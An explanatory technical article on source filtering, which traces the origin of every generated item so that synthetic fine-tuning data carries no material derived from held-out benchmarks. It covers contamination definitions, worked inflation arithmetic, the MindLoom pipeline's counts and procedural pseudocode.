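# Removing benchmark-derived items from synthetic fine-tuning data by tracing their sources: methods and limits

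## Why generated training data can contain the test

Developers now train language models on data that another model has written from existing problems. If some of those problems come from a test, the generated data can contain the test's questions or material made from them. Source filtering is a way to keep this material out of the training data. Developers record where each starting problem came from, then delete every generated item derived from a test on which they will report the trained model's score.

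### Fine-tuning data and its seeds

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model might follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy because they extend the pattern. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response, until it answers questions. In mathematics or science the response is usually a worked solution, so the model learns to produce worked solutions.

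The standard fine-tuning recipe around the time of ChatGPT's release needed about 10,000 pairs, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3, a later open recipe, uses about a million, and other models wrote most of them. One reason for the change is that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. Another is that strong models now write better responses than most people can provide at scale, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. The model that writes the items or their answers is called the generator model, and its output is synthetic fine-tuning data.

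A generator model can write problems from just a description of the topic, but the results are then hard to keep varied. Many methods therefore give the model a seed, which is an existing problem, document or code repository from which it makes a new item. Self-Instruct, an early method that Yang, Xerri and colleagues review, turned 175 seed tasks into more than 52,000 instructions. WizardLM has a model make human-written instructions harder, for instance by adding constraints. Other methods rewrite whole web documents as questions and answers.

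A good seed for generating difficult reasoning problems is itself difficult and has a checked answer. Benchmarks are collections of such problems, so they end up in seed pools. *MINDLOOM* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of the same name that breaks solved problems into reasoning steps and recombines the steps into new problems. Its reference corpus holds 58,526 problems from 16 datasets. Three of those datasets are also among the nine benchmarks on which Shen and colleagues score their trained models: HLE (expert-level questions across many fields), SciBench (college science) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition). Of the 11,433 generated records, 388 traced back to HLE, 188 to SciBench and 3 to AIME 2025. Shen and colleagues removed all 579 before training.

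### What a held-out benchmark measures

A held-out benchmark is a test set that developers intend to keep out of training. Its 30 or 500 questions matter mainly because they represent a much larger population of problems that the model will be given later. The score estimates how well the model will do on those problems.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write the target as an expected loss,

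R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))],

where X is a problem drawn from that population, Y its correct answer, f(X) the model's answer and L the penalty for a mismatch. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the share of the whole population that the model gets wrong. Nobody can observe the population, so the benchmark substitutes an average over N sampled items. That average is a fair estimate only if the items resemble the population and the model has not already adapted to them. A score on the training data fails the second condition by construction.

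*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines contamination as the leaking of test-set information into the training set, which results in an overly optimistic score. By this definition, a training file can be contaminated even if the text of the test doesn't appear anywhere in it.

Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "A bakery fills 18 trays with 24 rolls each and sells five-sixths of them by noon. How many rolls remain?" The answer is 72. A developer gathering mathematics problems downloads several public collections, including this benchmark. Using the bakery question as a seed, the developer prompts a generator model for a new problem that needs the same reasoning. The model generates this problem: "An orchard has 18 rows of 24 young trees. Frost kills all but a sixth of them. How many survive?"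 It also generates a solution: 18 times 24 is 432, and a sixth of 432 is 72. The problem is sound and the answer is correct, so the pair passes every quality check and enters the training file.

When the trained model is later tested on the benchmark's bakery question, it has already practised the multiplication and the division by six, and has seen that the result is 72. A correct answer still counts as success on an unseen problem. Nobody cheated, and a search of the training file for the bakery question's wording would find nothing.

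Yang, Chiang and colleagues examined CodeAlpaca, a published set of programming instructions that GPT-3.5 wrote, and found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. GPT-3.5 may have rephrased these tasks from seed examples in its prompts, but it might equally have been trained on HumanEval and reproduced the tasks from that training.

### How far a leak moves the score

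A simple accounting gives the size of the damage. Let f be the share of the test's items that leaked into training, p_leaked the model's accuracy on those items and p_clean its accuracy on the rest. Then

observed score = f · p_leaked + (1 − f) · p_clean.

Take a 500-item test with 6% of its items leaked, and a model that answers 95% of leaked items and 60% of clean ones correctly. The 30 leaked items yield 28.5 correct answers on average and the 470 clean items yield 282. Together that is 310.5 out of 500, or 62.1%. Without the leak the model would have scored 60%, so the inflation is 2.1 points. Subtracting p_clean from both sides of the formula gives the inflation directly:

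inflation = f · (p_leaked − p_clean) = 0.06 × 0.35 = 0.021.

The 95% is a pessimistic choice, though a model has reached it in an experiment. Yang, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on a rephrased copy of the entire GSM8K test, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. A few rephrased items scattered among thousands of others would probably raise the score less.

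The inflation depends on the gap between the two accuracies, so the same leak raises a stronger model's score less. A model that already answers 90% of clean items correctly gains 0.3 points, while the weaker one gained 2.1. If both trained on the contaminated file, the difference between their scores shrinks from 30 points to 28.2, which makes the comparison inaccurate even though the leak was the same for each.

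It is also easy to misjudge f, because it is a share of the test and can't be inferred from the leak's share of the training data. MindLoom's three AIME 2025 records were under 0.03% of the generated pool. But AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so if the three records came from three different questions, f would have been 10%. With the accuracies in the worked example, that would inflate the score by 3.5 points. Similarly, the 188 SciBench records could have come from up to 27% of that benchmark's 692 items.

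Short tests add a further difficulty because their scores move in large steps. On a 30-item test, one answer that changes from wrong to right adds 3.3 points, more than the whole effect of 30 leaked items in the 500-item example. Published leads are often this size. In the results of Shen and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 46.67% (14 of 30 questions) on AIME 2025 at the first attempt after training on MindLoom data, and 43.33% (13 of 30) after training on the best competing set. MindLoom discards its AIME 2025 seeds, so there is no particular reason to blame a leak for this lead, but a single leaked question would have been enough to produce it.

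The formula assumes that a leak raises accuracy only on the leaked items, so that p_clean is what the model would have scored with no leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that training on rewrites of some items can also raise accuracy on the rest of the same benchmark. When this happens, the formula understates the inflation.

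### An older rule: one source, one side

Statisticians faced this problem well before language models, mostly in data where one source contributes many records. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. An analyst estimating how well a classifier will do on new patients has only 30 independent cases. If the analyst splits the segments at random into training and test sets, nearly everyone appears in both. The classifier can then score well by learning traits of the individual, such as anatomy or the way a person moves, that don't help it classify new patients.

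The remedy is grouped splitting. Each record is labelled with its source, and the analyst assigns whole sources to one side of the split or the other. The split is valid when no source occurs on both sides. Derived records must stay with their sources too. Baygin and colleagues write, "Group source records and all derivatives before splitting."

*Data augmentation and multimodal learning for predicting drug response in patient-derived xenografts* (2022) applies the rule to models that predict how human tumours growing in mice respond to drugs. The dataset included artificial extra samples for pairs of drugs. Because an extra sample represents the same experiment as its original, the researchers kept the two together in each of their 100 splits. MindLoom also follows the rule in one of its internal steps, splitting the data for its retrieval model 80/20 by source ID, the label for where a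 problem came from. The retrieval model picks the reasoning step to add next.

Data augmentation, which makes extra examples by altering existing ones, breaks the separation between training and test data when it comes before the split. Suppose an analyst makes one altered copy of every record, pools originals and copies, and sends a random 80% of the pool to training. Each original in the test set then has about an 80% chance that its copy is in training. With three copies of each record, the chance that at least one is in training rises to about 99%. The test set still looks separate because no record appears in both sets, but nearly every item in it has a close variant in training.

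Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured how much a test score can be inflated by augmenting data before splitting it into training and test sets. They generated 10,000 random points and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. They augmented the data with SMOTE, which creates new examples of the rarer class from existing ones. The classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.95 when they applied it before.

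They then re-implemented eleven real studies that had reported very high scores for predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. All eleven had passed peer review, some at well-regarded journals. They could come close to the published figures only by augmenting the data before splitting it into training and test sets. For one study, which had reported an AUC of 99.44 on a scale of 100, they got 99.28 when they augmented before splitting and 62.36 when they correctly split first. Across all eleven, splitting first gave AUCs between about 47 and 62.

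The problem here comes more from the copies than from the order of steps itself. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark on customers who leave a telephone company, compares two ways of compensating for a rare class under the same faulty ordering. SMOTE inflated the accuracy, but giving the rare class more weight did not, since it creates no new records.

Generating fine-tuning data from seeds is data augmentation done with a language model. The orchard problem is an altered copy of the bakery problem, so a developer who trains on the first and tests on the second has put versions of the same problem in both the training and test sets. The decision is simpler here than in the medical example, where an analyst with 30 patients can choose which of them go to the test set. A benchmark's makers fixed its contents in advance, so any seed from the benchmark is already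 in the test set, and the developer can only delete that seed's descendants from the training data.

A source filter compares the source ID recorded for each generated item's seed with a blocklist of source IDs whose descendants may not enter training, and deletes the matches. In the invented example, the orchard problem still has the bakery question's source ID, so the filter removes it however little the two texts have in common. Because the filter ignores wording, it also keeps an item equivalent to a test question if the item's record points to a different source. If the records are correct and the blocklist covers the benchmark, no training item that passes the filter has a recorded origin in the test.

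## Shared origin and shared content are different things

A source filter selects items by their origin, but leaked items raise a benchmark score because of their content. Shared origin and shared content usually go together, because a model that generates variations of a problem tends to keep much of the original. But either can occur alone. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures whether AI agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists them as separate ways test information reaches a model: samples from a common source can end up in both the training and test sets, and test samples can be near-duplicates of training samples.

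### Descent and equivalence

A generated item has exact-source overlap with a benchmark item when the two share a recorded origin, whatever their wording. The orchard problem has this overlap with its seed, the bakery question. Rewriting the orchard problem again would not remove the overlap, because the overlap depends on the item's history.

Duplication depends only on content, so anyone who has both texts can check for it without knowing how either was produced. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item an exact duplicate if it contains the test item verbatim, apart from formatting. A near-duplicate differs only by small edits, such as "24 rolls apiece" for "24 rolls each". A semantic duplicate has different wording but equivalent content, and the simplest case is a paraphrase.

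Two items can share only their origin, only their content, both, or neither. The table gives an invented example of each case, compared with the bakery question: "A bakery fills 18 trays with 24 rolls each and sells five-sixths of them by noon. How many rolls remain?" (answer: 72).

| | Equivalent in content | Not equivalent in content |
|---|---|---|
| **Descended from the bakery question** | Orchard problem, a reworded copy: "An orchard has 18 rows of 24 young trees. Frost kills all but a sixth of them. How many survive?" (72). The filter removes it, correctly. | Tray problem, evolved until it tests something else: "A bakery has 432 rolls and must put the same number on every tray. How many different numbers of trays could it use?" (20). The filter removes it, probably without need. |
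| **Not descended from it** | Theatre problem, written independently: "A theatre has 24 rows of 18 seats, and five-sixths of the seats are taken. How many are empty?" (72). The filter misses it. | Rectangle problem, unrelated: "A rectangle has a perimeter of 34 cm and a diagonal of 13 cm. What is its area?" (60 cm²). The filter keeps it, correctly. |

A generator model could produce the tray problem in a few rounds of rewriting, by dropping the sale and then asking how else the bakery could divide the same 432 rolls. Solving it requires factoring 432 into 2⁴ × 3³ to find that it has 5 × 4 = 20 divisors, which doesn't help with calculating what remains after five-sixths of a quantity is gone. Deleting the tray problem therefore removes a sound training example and provides little protection.

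The theatre problem requires the same arithmetic as the bakery question, including the product 432 and the answer. If it comes from a textbook whose author never saw the benchmark, its record lists the textbook as its source, so source tracing doesn't remove it.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues found such a pair in MATH, a collection of competition problems split into training and test parts. A test problem asks for the number of three-digit multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many three-digit numbers 11 divides. Perhaps both go back to an older problem, but a filter that traces sources can't use that link unless someone recorded it. Shen and colleagues keep records seeded from MATH's training part while testing on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH questions. They removed those 500 questions from the corpus and describe the remaining MATH records as having no overlap with the test. Removing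 those items doesn't establish whether any remaining problem asks the same thing as a test question.

Complete records would prevent neither error, because both come from deciding by origin.

### Three definitions applied to the same pairs

The columns of the table depend on what counts as equivalent, and published definitions disagree about that.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, even if the two differ in setting and wording. A harder training problem that includes the test problem is a duplicate, because a model that can solve the whole problem can also solve that part, but a training problem that covers only part of the test problem is not.

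NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) has a language model compare a training text with a benchmark question and choose one of six labels. Four of them count as contamination:

- Direct copy: the training text reproduces the question with at most minor edits.
- Paraphrase: it restates the same specific problem.
- Answer leakage: solving it yields the benchmark's answer, for instance because the benchmark question is one of its steps.
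- Method leakage: the same method solves both, and only surface details or numbers differ.

The remaining labels are "style overlap", which means a shared topic or format, and "no contamination". The judge also rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4, and NVIDIA removes an item only if it has a contaminating label and a rating of at least 3.

String-based definitions look for shared sequences of words, called n-grams, or of characters. According to Yang, Chiang and colleagues, the GPT-3 paper treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination. The GPT-4 report used 50 characters. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) flags a document if it shares a run of ten words. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) slides an eight-word window over the text, flags an item if more than half of it matches, and then searches further by meaning.

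Two more variants of the bakery question help separate these definitions. The new-numbers problem keeps the wording but has 15 trays of 32 rolls, with five-eighths sold (answer: 180). The takings problem builds on the original: "A bakery fills 18 trays with 24 rolls each. It sells five-sixths of them by noon for 50 cents apiece and the rest later for 30 cents. How much money does it take?" (answer: $201.60).

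| Training item | Does learning it suffice for the bakery question? | Best-fitting NVIDIA label | Longest shared run of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy ("apiece" for "each") | Yes | Direct copy | 11 |
| Orchard problem | Yes | Paraphrase or method leakage | 2 |
| Theatre problem | Yes | Paraphrase or method leakage | 2 |
| New-numbers problem | Yes, if the model learns the method | Method leakage | 8 |
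| Takings problem | Yes | Answer leakage | 9 |
| Tray problem | No | Style overlap | 2 |
| Rectangle problem | No | No contamination | 1 |

A 13-word rule flags nothing here, because one changed word splits the near copy into matching runs of 8 and 11 words. A ten-word rule and the eight-word window both catch only the near copy. The window matches 8 of the bakery question's 20 words in the new-numbers problem and 9 in the takings problem, too few to flag either. The rules do somewhat better on longer questions, which leave more room for a long match. The rules can also flag harmless items. Yang, Chiang and colleagues show two different group theory questions that share a long run of words only because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

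The choice of definition therefore affects what a low count means. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that its ten-word rule flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 generated documents (0.057%) in the worst configuration, and calls the contamination negligible. But a model had generated these documents by rephrasing web text, and the rule would probably miss a benchmark question that had been reworded.

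The functional test and NVIDIA's labels agree on most of the table but differ on the new-numbers problem. Under the functional test it is a duplicate, while under NVIDIA's rule it stays in the training data if the judge considers the advantage small. The functional test also has a gap here, because it depends on what follows from "learning to solve" an item, and a model might learn only that the answer is 180. GSM8K has a real pair of this kind. Its training and test sets each contain a puzzle about the ages of three people, with the same relations between the ages but different numbers. Yang, Chiang and colleagues worry that models would memorise the solution pattern, but they leave open whether this is contamination.

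Even one team's definition can shift between benchmarks. For MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, Spiesberger and colleagues told their model judge to look for the same task or a larger one that includes it. For CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they asked whether seeing the training problem "could help solve the test problem", and counted two problems as related if they shared a key insight. A follow-up check asked whether the training problem supplied significant insight for a major part of the test problem. These conditions are much weaker than the one for MBPP, because a training problem can help with a test problem without being enough to solve it. Pairs in which the training problem contains the test problem, as with the takings problem and the bakery question, were also hard to judge. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs the researchers had labelled as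 the same task, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem contained the test problem.

Evaluations of detection methods can also confuse descent with content. To test its method, NVIDIA transformed benchmark questions in 13 ways and counted every result as contamination, however much it had changed. This defines contamination by descent, but the method compares texts. It detected 93–97% of the paraphrases on two benchmarks, but only 65–74% of the versions that a model had made progressively more abstract. NVIDIA notes that the most heavily changed texts often no longer identify their source question. Some of the apparent misses are therefore like the tray problem, and a content comparison should not flag them.

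### Whether an evolved item is contamination

The tray problem raises the question of whether an item should count as contamination if a generator model made it by changing both the question and the answer of a benchmark item. The definitions do not settle this.

Changing both the question and the answer is not enough to make an item harmless. Both are new in the takings problem, but its solver still has to find the 72 unsold rolls. NVIDIA found real cases in its candidate training data. Some MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese and asked for a quantity computed from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Other items had the answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as an intermediate step.

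It is also hard to know in advance how much of a seed will survive. MindLoom starts by cutting a problem's solution into short pieces and writing a simplified question that needs only the last piece. In one case the original problem asks for the area of the region 1 ≤ r ≤ 2, 0 ≤ θ ≤ π/2 in polar coordinates. The simplified question supplies the inner integral,

∫₁² r dr = 3/2,

and leaves only the integration over θ. This covers part of the original, so by the functional test it is not a duplicate. MindLoom then adds up to three reasoning steps from a bank built out of many problems. For a finance problem, the first step it picked came from that same problem and restored a derivation that the simplification had taken out. The later steps made the question harder still. When the first step didn't fit, which happened in 4,022 of 12,636 attempts, the pipeline fell back to the seed. A single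 benchmark question can thus have descendants that are a fragment of it, nearly all of it, or a larger problem that contains it.

The harder cases are items that keep only the seed's method or style. Several definitions of contamination are broad enough to include them. *FictionalQA* (2025) counts the leaking of test samples, or of other information about the test set, as contamination if it inflates performance. Nobody can apply that definition just by reading an item, because it depends on how the item affects performance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which examines whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, warns that memorising partial answers or closely related information can also undermine a result. This applies where the way a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer.

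*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes how this could happen. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may still have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand, it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. The guide calls exposure to a benchmark's training examples "task contamination". It treats leaked test items as more severe but says both can inflate scores. This concern is relevant to MindLoom because Shen and colleagues want their generated problems to mirror the way experts construct hard ones.

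The argument for keeping such items is that models are supposed to acquire skills through practice. A mathematics test samples mathematical skill, and a model that learns a method from one problem and applies it to another has shown that skill. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark that limits contamination, distinguishes between training data that contains test items and training data that is merely similar to them. It calls training on the 2023 edition of a mathematics contest and testing on the 2024 edition "fair game". *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses "domain-level contamination" for tests on separate items from the same benchmark, but says that these tests measure generalisation within a domain and not direct leakage, so the term "contamination" alone does not show that test items leaked.

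Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more general form of this defence, which holds that if developers aim to cover every common task in training, it may not matter whether a model generalises beyond what it has seen. They accept that aim as legitimate, but argue that developers should then say openly that the score no longer has its usual statistical meaning. They add that filling in between familiar examples may be less useful in practice than handling new ones.

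The contest example does not quite fit an item made from the test itself. The 2023 problems were there before anyone wrote the 2024 paper, so practising on them can't favour whichever topics the 2024 paper happens to include. A generator model that starts from the 2024 paper produces practice on exactly those topics. Suppose a subject has 200 equally common techniques, and a 30-item test uses 30 of them, one per item. A model answers 80% of questions on techniques it has practised and 50% of the others. If it practises the 30 techniques from the test, it scores 80%. Its accuracy over the whole subject is only

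(30/200) × 80% + (170/200) × 50% = 54.5%.

If the developer had chosen 30 techniques without looking at the test, the expected score would also have been 54.5%, which is correct. The model learns real skills in both cases, and neither case requires the training data to duplicate a test item. The score is wrong in the first case because the test determined what the model practised.

This is a good reason to remove evolved items that retain a technique from their seed. It is a weak reason to remove the tray problem, whose technique the bakery question does not use. Some evidence suggests that items with only a general resemblance to test items do no harm. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained on the texts closest in meaning to test items, excluding duplicates, scores did not improve. But those texts came from a general training corpus, and items made from the test may keep more of its methods.

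Separating the harmless benchmark-derived items from the rest would require judging the technique in every item, and a model judge already has trouble with the simpler task of deciding whether one problem contains another. Removing all of them by origin takes less work and is safer, as long as other seeds are plentiful. For MindLoom, this removed about 5% of the generated records. If a benchmark supplies most of the seeds, the developer can keep the generated items and report scores on a different test.

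## Running a source filter, from seed to training file

A source filter needs a record of each item's origin that stays with the item through every processing step up to the training file. Comparing those records with a blocklist takes a few lines of code. Most of the work is keeping the records complete and knowing which source names to block.

### The procedure

1. While loading each dataset, write a source ID into every problem, along with the problem's number in that dataset. Do this before merging, shuffling or deduplicating anything.
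2. At every generation step, copy both labels from the parent to the new item. The program that calls the generator model should do the copying, because a model may garble or omit an ID that it has to repeat.
3. For each benchmark on which the trained model will get a reported score, find every source ID under which the seed pool contains it. These IDs form the blocklist.
4. Compare each generated item's source ID with the blocklist.
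5. Drop the items that match. Set aside any item whose source ID is missing or unfamiliar.
6. Count the items from each source before and after. The kept, dropped and set-aside items must add up to the number that went in.
7. Save the dropped items with the reason for dropping them and the version of the blocklist.

```
# 1. load
for dataset in seed_datasets:
    for problem in dataset:
        problem.source_id   = dataset.id
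        problem.source_item = problem.number

# 2. generate
child = generate(parent)
child.source_id   = parent.source_id
child.source_item = parent.source_item

# 3. map benchmarks to source IDs
for benchmark in reported_benchmarks:
    blocklist.add_all(ids_in_seed_pool(benchmark))

# 4-5. join and drop
for item in generated:
    if item.source_id not in seed_pool_ids:  set_aside.add(item)
    elif item.source_id in blocklist:        dropped.add(item)
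    else:                                    kept.add(item)

# 6-7. count and log
assert len(kept) + len(dropped) + len(set_aside) == len(generated)
print_counts_per_source(kept, dropped)
save(dropped, set_aside, blocklist)
```

Without the set-aside group, a filter that only drops items on the blocklist would keep every item whose origin is unknown, because a blank source ID is never on the blocklist. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster reinforcement learning for AI agents, has a similar rule, under which doubtful cases stay on record as ambiguous and are not certified clean. Its final list of tasks comes with the numbers of candidate overlaps, confirmed overlaps and exclusions.

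### What the provenance record holds

The filter reads only the source ID. The other fields help a developer later check whether that ID was right, or run a different filter without regenerating the data.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Item ID | Which generated item is this? |
| Source ID | Which dataset, document or repository did the seed come from? |
| Source item number | Which problem in that dataset, and in which split? |
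| Source version | Which copy of the dataset did the loader read? |
| Hash of the seed's text | Does the same problem also occur under another source ID? |
| Parents and their roles | What went into the item besides the seed? |
| Steps applied, and whether each succeeded | Is the text new, or still the seed's own? |
| Generator model and prompt version | Which model wrote the item, and from what instructions? |
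| Run ID and time | Which run produced the item? |
| Filter decision and blocklist version | Did the filter keep the item, and under which rules? |

For MindLoom, the source item number would show how many different questions the 188 SciBench records come from, which the published counts don't show.

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and identical texts always give the same code. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use hashes to trace 1.45 million problems through public datasets for reinforcement learning. They record seven fields for each problem: the hash, the full prompt, the question, the answer, the source, an identifier and the date. They go through the datasets in order of release, creating an entry for each new hash and adding the identifier, date, answer and source of each later occurrence to that entry. A problem that appears in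 several datasets under different names therefore has a single entry.

Changing a single character changes the hash, so the text needs cleaning first. Some datasets append formatting instructions to every prompt, which would give copies of the same problem different hashes. Huang and colleagues manually checked 30 to 50 samples from each dataset to work out how to extract the bare question. *ThunderSync* evens out the spacing before hashing the instructions, solutions and tests.

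Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, record the source, the type of derivation, their confidence and the supporting evidence for each link between a dataset and an ancestor. They need the last two because they reconstruct the links from papers and web pages, sometimes years later. A pipeline that records its sources during generation needs neither for its own steps, but it still needs both for seed datasets that other people built.

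Developers can publish the record with the data in a standard format. Croissant 1.1, a metadata format from MLCommons (2026), describes a dataset's history through entities, activities and agents. For generated data, the entities would be the seeds and generated items, the activities the generation steps, and the agents the developers and their models. Each item still needs its own source ID alongside this dataset-level description, because the filter keeps or removes items individually.

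### MindLoom's pipeline and its counts

MindLoom publishes enough counts to follow its records from source problem to training file. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 first attempts each of the 58,526 source problems three times, and the same model judges the answers. MindLoom keeps the problems that the model solved in only some attempts, and those that it failed all three times but then solved in its slower "thinking" mode. The remaining problems are hard but have at least one solution that the judge accepted.

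The next stage breaks these solutions into "thought modes". A thought mode is one reasoning requirement that makes a problem harder, described so that a model can build it into another problem. It has four parts: a one-sentence summary, a detailed description of the change to the problem, the general knowledge the solver needs, and the specific values involved.

Shen and colleagues give a probability problem as one example. Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents, which is 1/3. MindLoom works backwards from the end of the solution. It first writes a simplified question: if Bob's bag has six balls, two of them the colour that Alice gave him, what is the chance that he picks that colour? It then removes one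 hint at a time, such as the fact that Bob must return the duplicated colour, and gets back to the original problem after four steps. Each step yields a thought mode.

MindLoom extracted such chains from 8,322 problems, about one in seven. They contain 32,269 thought modes, or 3.88 per problem.

To make a new problem, MindLoom takes a simplified question and retrieves the 20 thought modes that seem to suit it best. It picks one using a score that favours a good fit and types it has used too little so far. DeepSeek V3.2 then rewrites the question to include the new requirement. This can happen up to three times per starting question. A model attempts each resulting question three times, and a judge marks the attempts. MindLoom generated 11,433 records from 7,515 starting questions.

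The source filter comes at this point. It traces each record to its simplified question, from there to the original problem, and from there to a dataset. It then compares the dataset with three blocked IDs:

| Blocked source ID | Benchmark | Problems in the corpus | Generated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| opencompassAIME2025 | AIME 2025 | 30 | 3 |
| xw27scibench | SciBench | 692 | 188 |
| caishle | HLE | 2,500 | 388 |

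A reader can check the published totals from these figures:

- Dropped: 3 + 188 + 388 = 579.
- Kept: 11,433 − 579 = 10,854.
- Share kept: 10,854 / 11,433 = 94.9%.
- Lost at the last stage: 10,854 − 9,230 = 1,624.

The last stage writes a training example only if the judge accepted at least one solution, and 15% of the remaining records failed this check. Some of the 579 benchmark-derived records would probably have failed too. At the same rate, about 490 of them would have reached the training file without the source filter. Running the two filters in the opposite order would give the same training file but a smaller count of benchmark-derived records, so readers need to know the order to compare such counts between papers.

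Shen and colleagues also break down the final file by source, which allows an independent check. The breakdown lists 11 datasets, whose counts add up to 9,230, and includes none of the three blocked datasets. The count of 11 is consistent with removing those three from the 14 datasets that supplied the 8,322 decomposed problems.

The generation stage recorded 12,636 outputs, but only 11,433 records reached the filter, and the published stage counts do not account for the other 1,203. These outputs can do harm only if someone later adds them to a training file. A log listing them by source would show whether any came from a benchmark.

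### Records that still hold the seed

Sometimes the retrieved thought mode does not suit the question. For example, one question was to find the cosine of an angle in a right triangle with two given sides. The thought mode required simplifying a complex fraction with nested radicals, but the question had nothing to simplify. The model labeled the pair incompatible, and MindLoom recorded a "seed/original fallback output", its published algorithm's term for a record that holds the simplified question or the original problem instead of a new one.

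Fallback outputs also went on to the later stages. Only 8,614 steps succeeded, so if each of the 11,433 records corresponds to one output of the generation stage, at least 2,819 of them are fallbacks. There were 4,022 fallbacks in all, so they make up between 25% and 35% of the pool. If benchmark problems produced fallbacks as often as the others, about 140 to 200 of the 579 dropped records were fallbacks.

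Because of the fallback, a developer can't safely assume that generated data is at least one rewrite away from the benchmark, or that a missed source ID does limited damage. If the record holds the original problem, an unfiltered training file would contain the test question itself with a worked solution. If it holds the simplified question, the file can still reveal the answer, because MindLoom builds that question from the end of the original solution. In the example with the coloured balls, both questions have the answer 1/3. This would be answer leakage under NVIDIA's labels.

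A developer can use the field for applied steps to count the fallbacks from each source, or to drop them all if the purpose was to train on new problems.

### Filtering before or after generation

A developer can apply the blocklist to the seeds before generation or to the generated items afterwards. MindLoom does it afterwards.

Filtering the seeds avoids work that the developer will throw away. For MindLoom, the saving would have been modest because the three benchmarks supplied 3,222 of the 58,526 problems, or 5.5%. Removing them at the start would have avoided 9,666 first attempts at solutions, three per problem, and another 1,737 attempts at the 579 generated questions. The saving is much larger if benchmarks supply half the seeds.

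A better reason to filter early is that seeds can influence more than the problems generated from them. MindLoom extracted its thought modes and trained its retrieval model while the benchmark problems were still in the corpus, so a problem generated from an allowed seed can also draw on a thought mode from a benchmark. Removing the benchmark seeds first would have kept this material out of every later step.

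*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a particularly strict form of early separation. The project needed a synthetic training set of 553 tasks to build programs from the recorded work of a stronger model. Its developers excluded every benchmark task by ID, and they never read the tasks in one of their three test suites. The two frontier models that helped build the programs saw no benchmark data. The developers also compared the training texts with the benchmark texts and rewrote or dropped close matches. Such separation is practical when people design the tasks from scratch, but harder when the seeds come from large public collections, whose contents the developer may not know. Li and colleagues recommend tracing the ancestry of such a collection before adding it, although this works only as far as its creators documented their sources.

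Filtering afterwards lets one pool serve several test suites. MindLoom's final file contains 71 examples that trace back to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Shen and colleagues do not use as a test. A team that wanted to report a score on GPQA Diamond could add its source ID to the blocklist, drop the 71 examples and train on the remaining 9,159. For SuperGPQA, a much larger collection of expert questions, the same filter would remove 6,378 examples and leave only 2,852. In either case the team would know within minutes how many examples it would lose, without generating anything. This requires each example's source ID, so a published pool should include that field. However, the remaining examples would still contain thought modes taken from the newly blocked dataset.

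The disadvantage is that a pool containing benchmark material stays on disk, where other programs can read it. MindLoom's run also produced a second training file of 9,067 examples in a format for thinking models, and a separate export of 4,106 hard questions. Every such file needs the filter. With early filtering, a rejected seed never enters the pipeline, so a new export cannot include it.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, check at both ends, though they compare texts rather than source IDs. They generated 686,000 textbooks for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training and fine-tuning. For each section of a book, the generator model received ten passages from a large collection of documents. The researchers searched both the source documents and the finished books for any run of 13 words that also occurs in a benchmark. The search flagged 12,825 source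 documents and 579 books, in each case about 0.07% of the text. (That MindLoom also removed 579 records is a coincidence.)

Searching the source documents can find a benchmark question before the generator rewords it, while searching the books can find one that the generator remembered from its own training. Tao and colleagues removed the 579 books but describe the search of the source documents as an audit. If the flagged documents stayed in the pool, the generator could have reworded a benchmark question so thoroughly that the search of the books missed it. With source IDs, a developer could instead find every book that drew on a flagged document. This would require a record of all the passages behind each book, since a typical book has around 16 sections.

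Their log is a good model for a source filter's log. For each flagged text, it stores the matching word sequences, the benchmark they come from and how much matched, so that someone can later check whether the match was real.

For most projects it makes sense to filter twice. The developer uses a blocklist to remove seeds that come from any benchmark already chosen for testing, generates the data, and then applies the same blocklist to the final file. The second pass should drop nothing. If it drops an item, benchmark material has entered by a route the first pass didn't cover, and the developer can use the item's record to look for that route.

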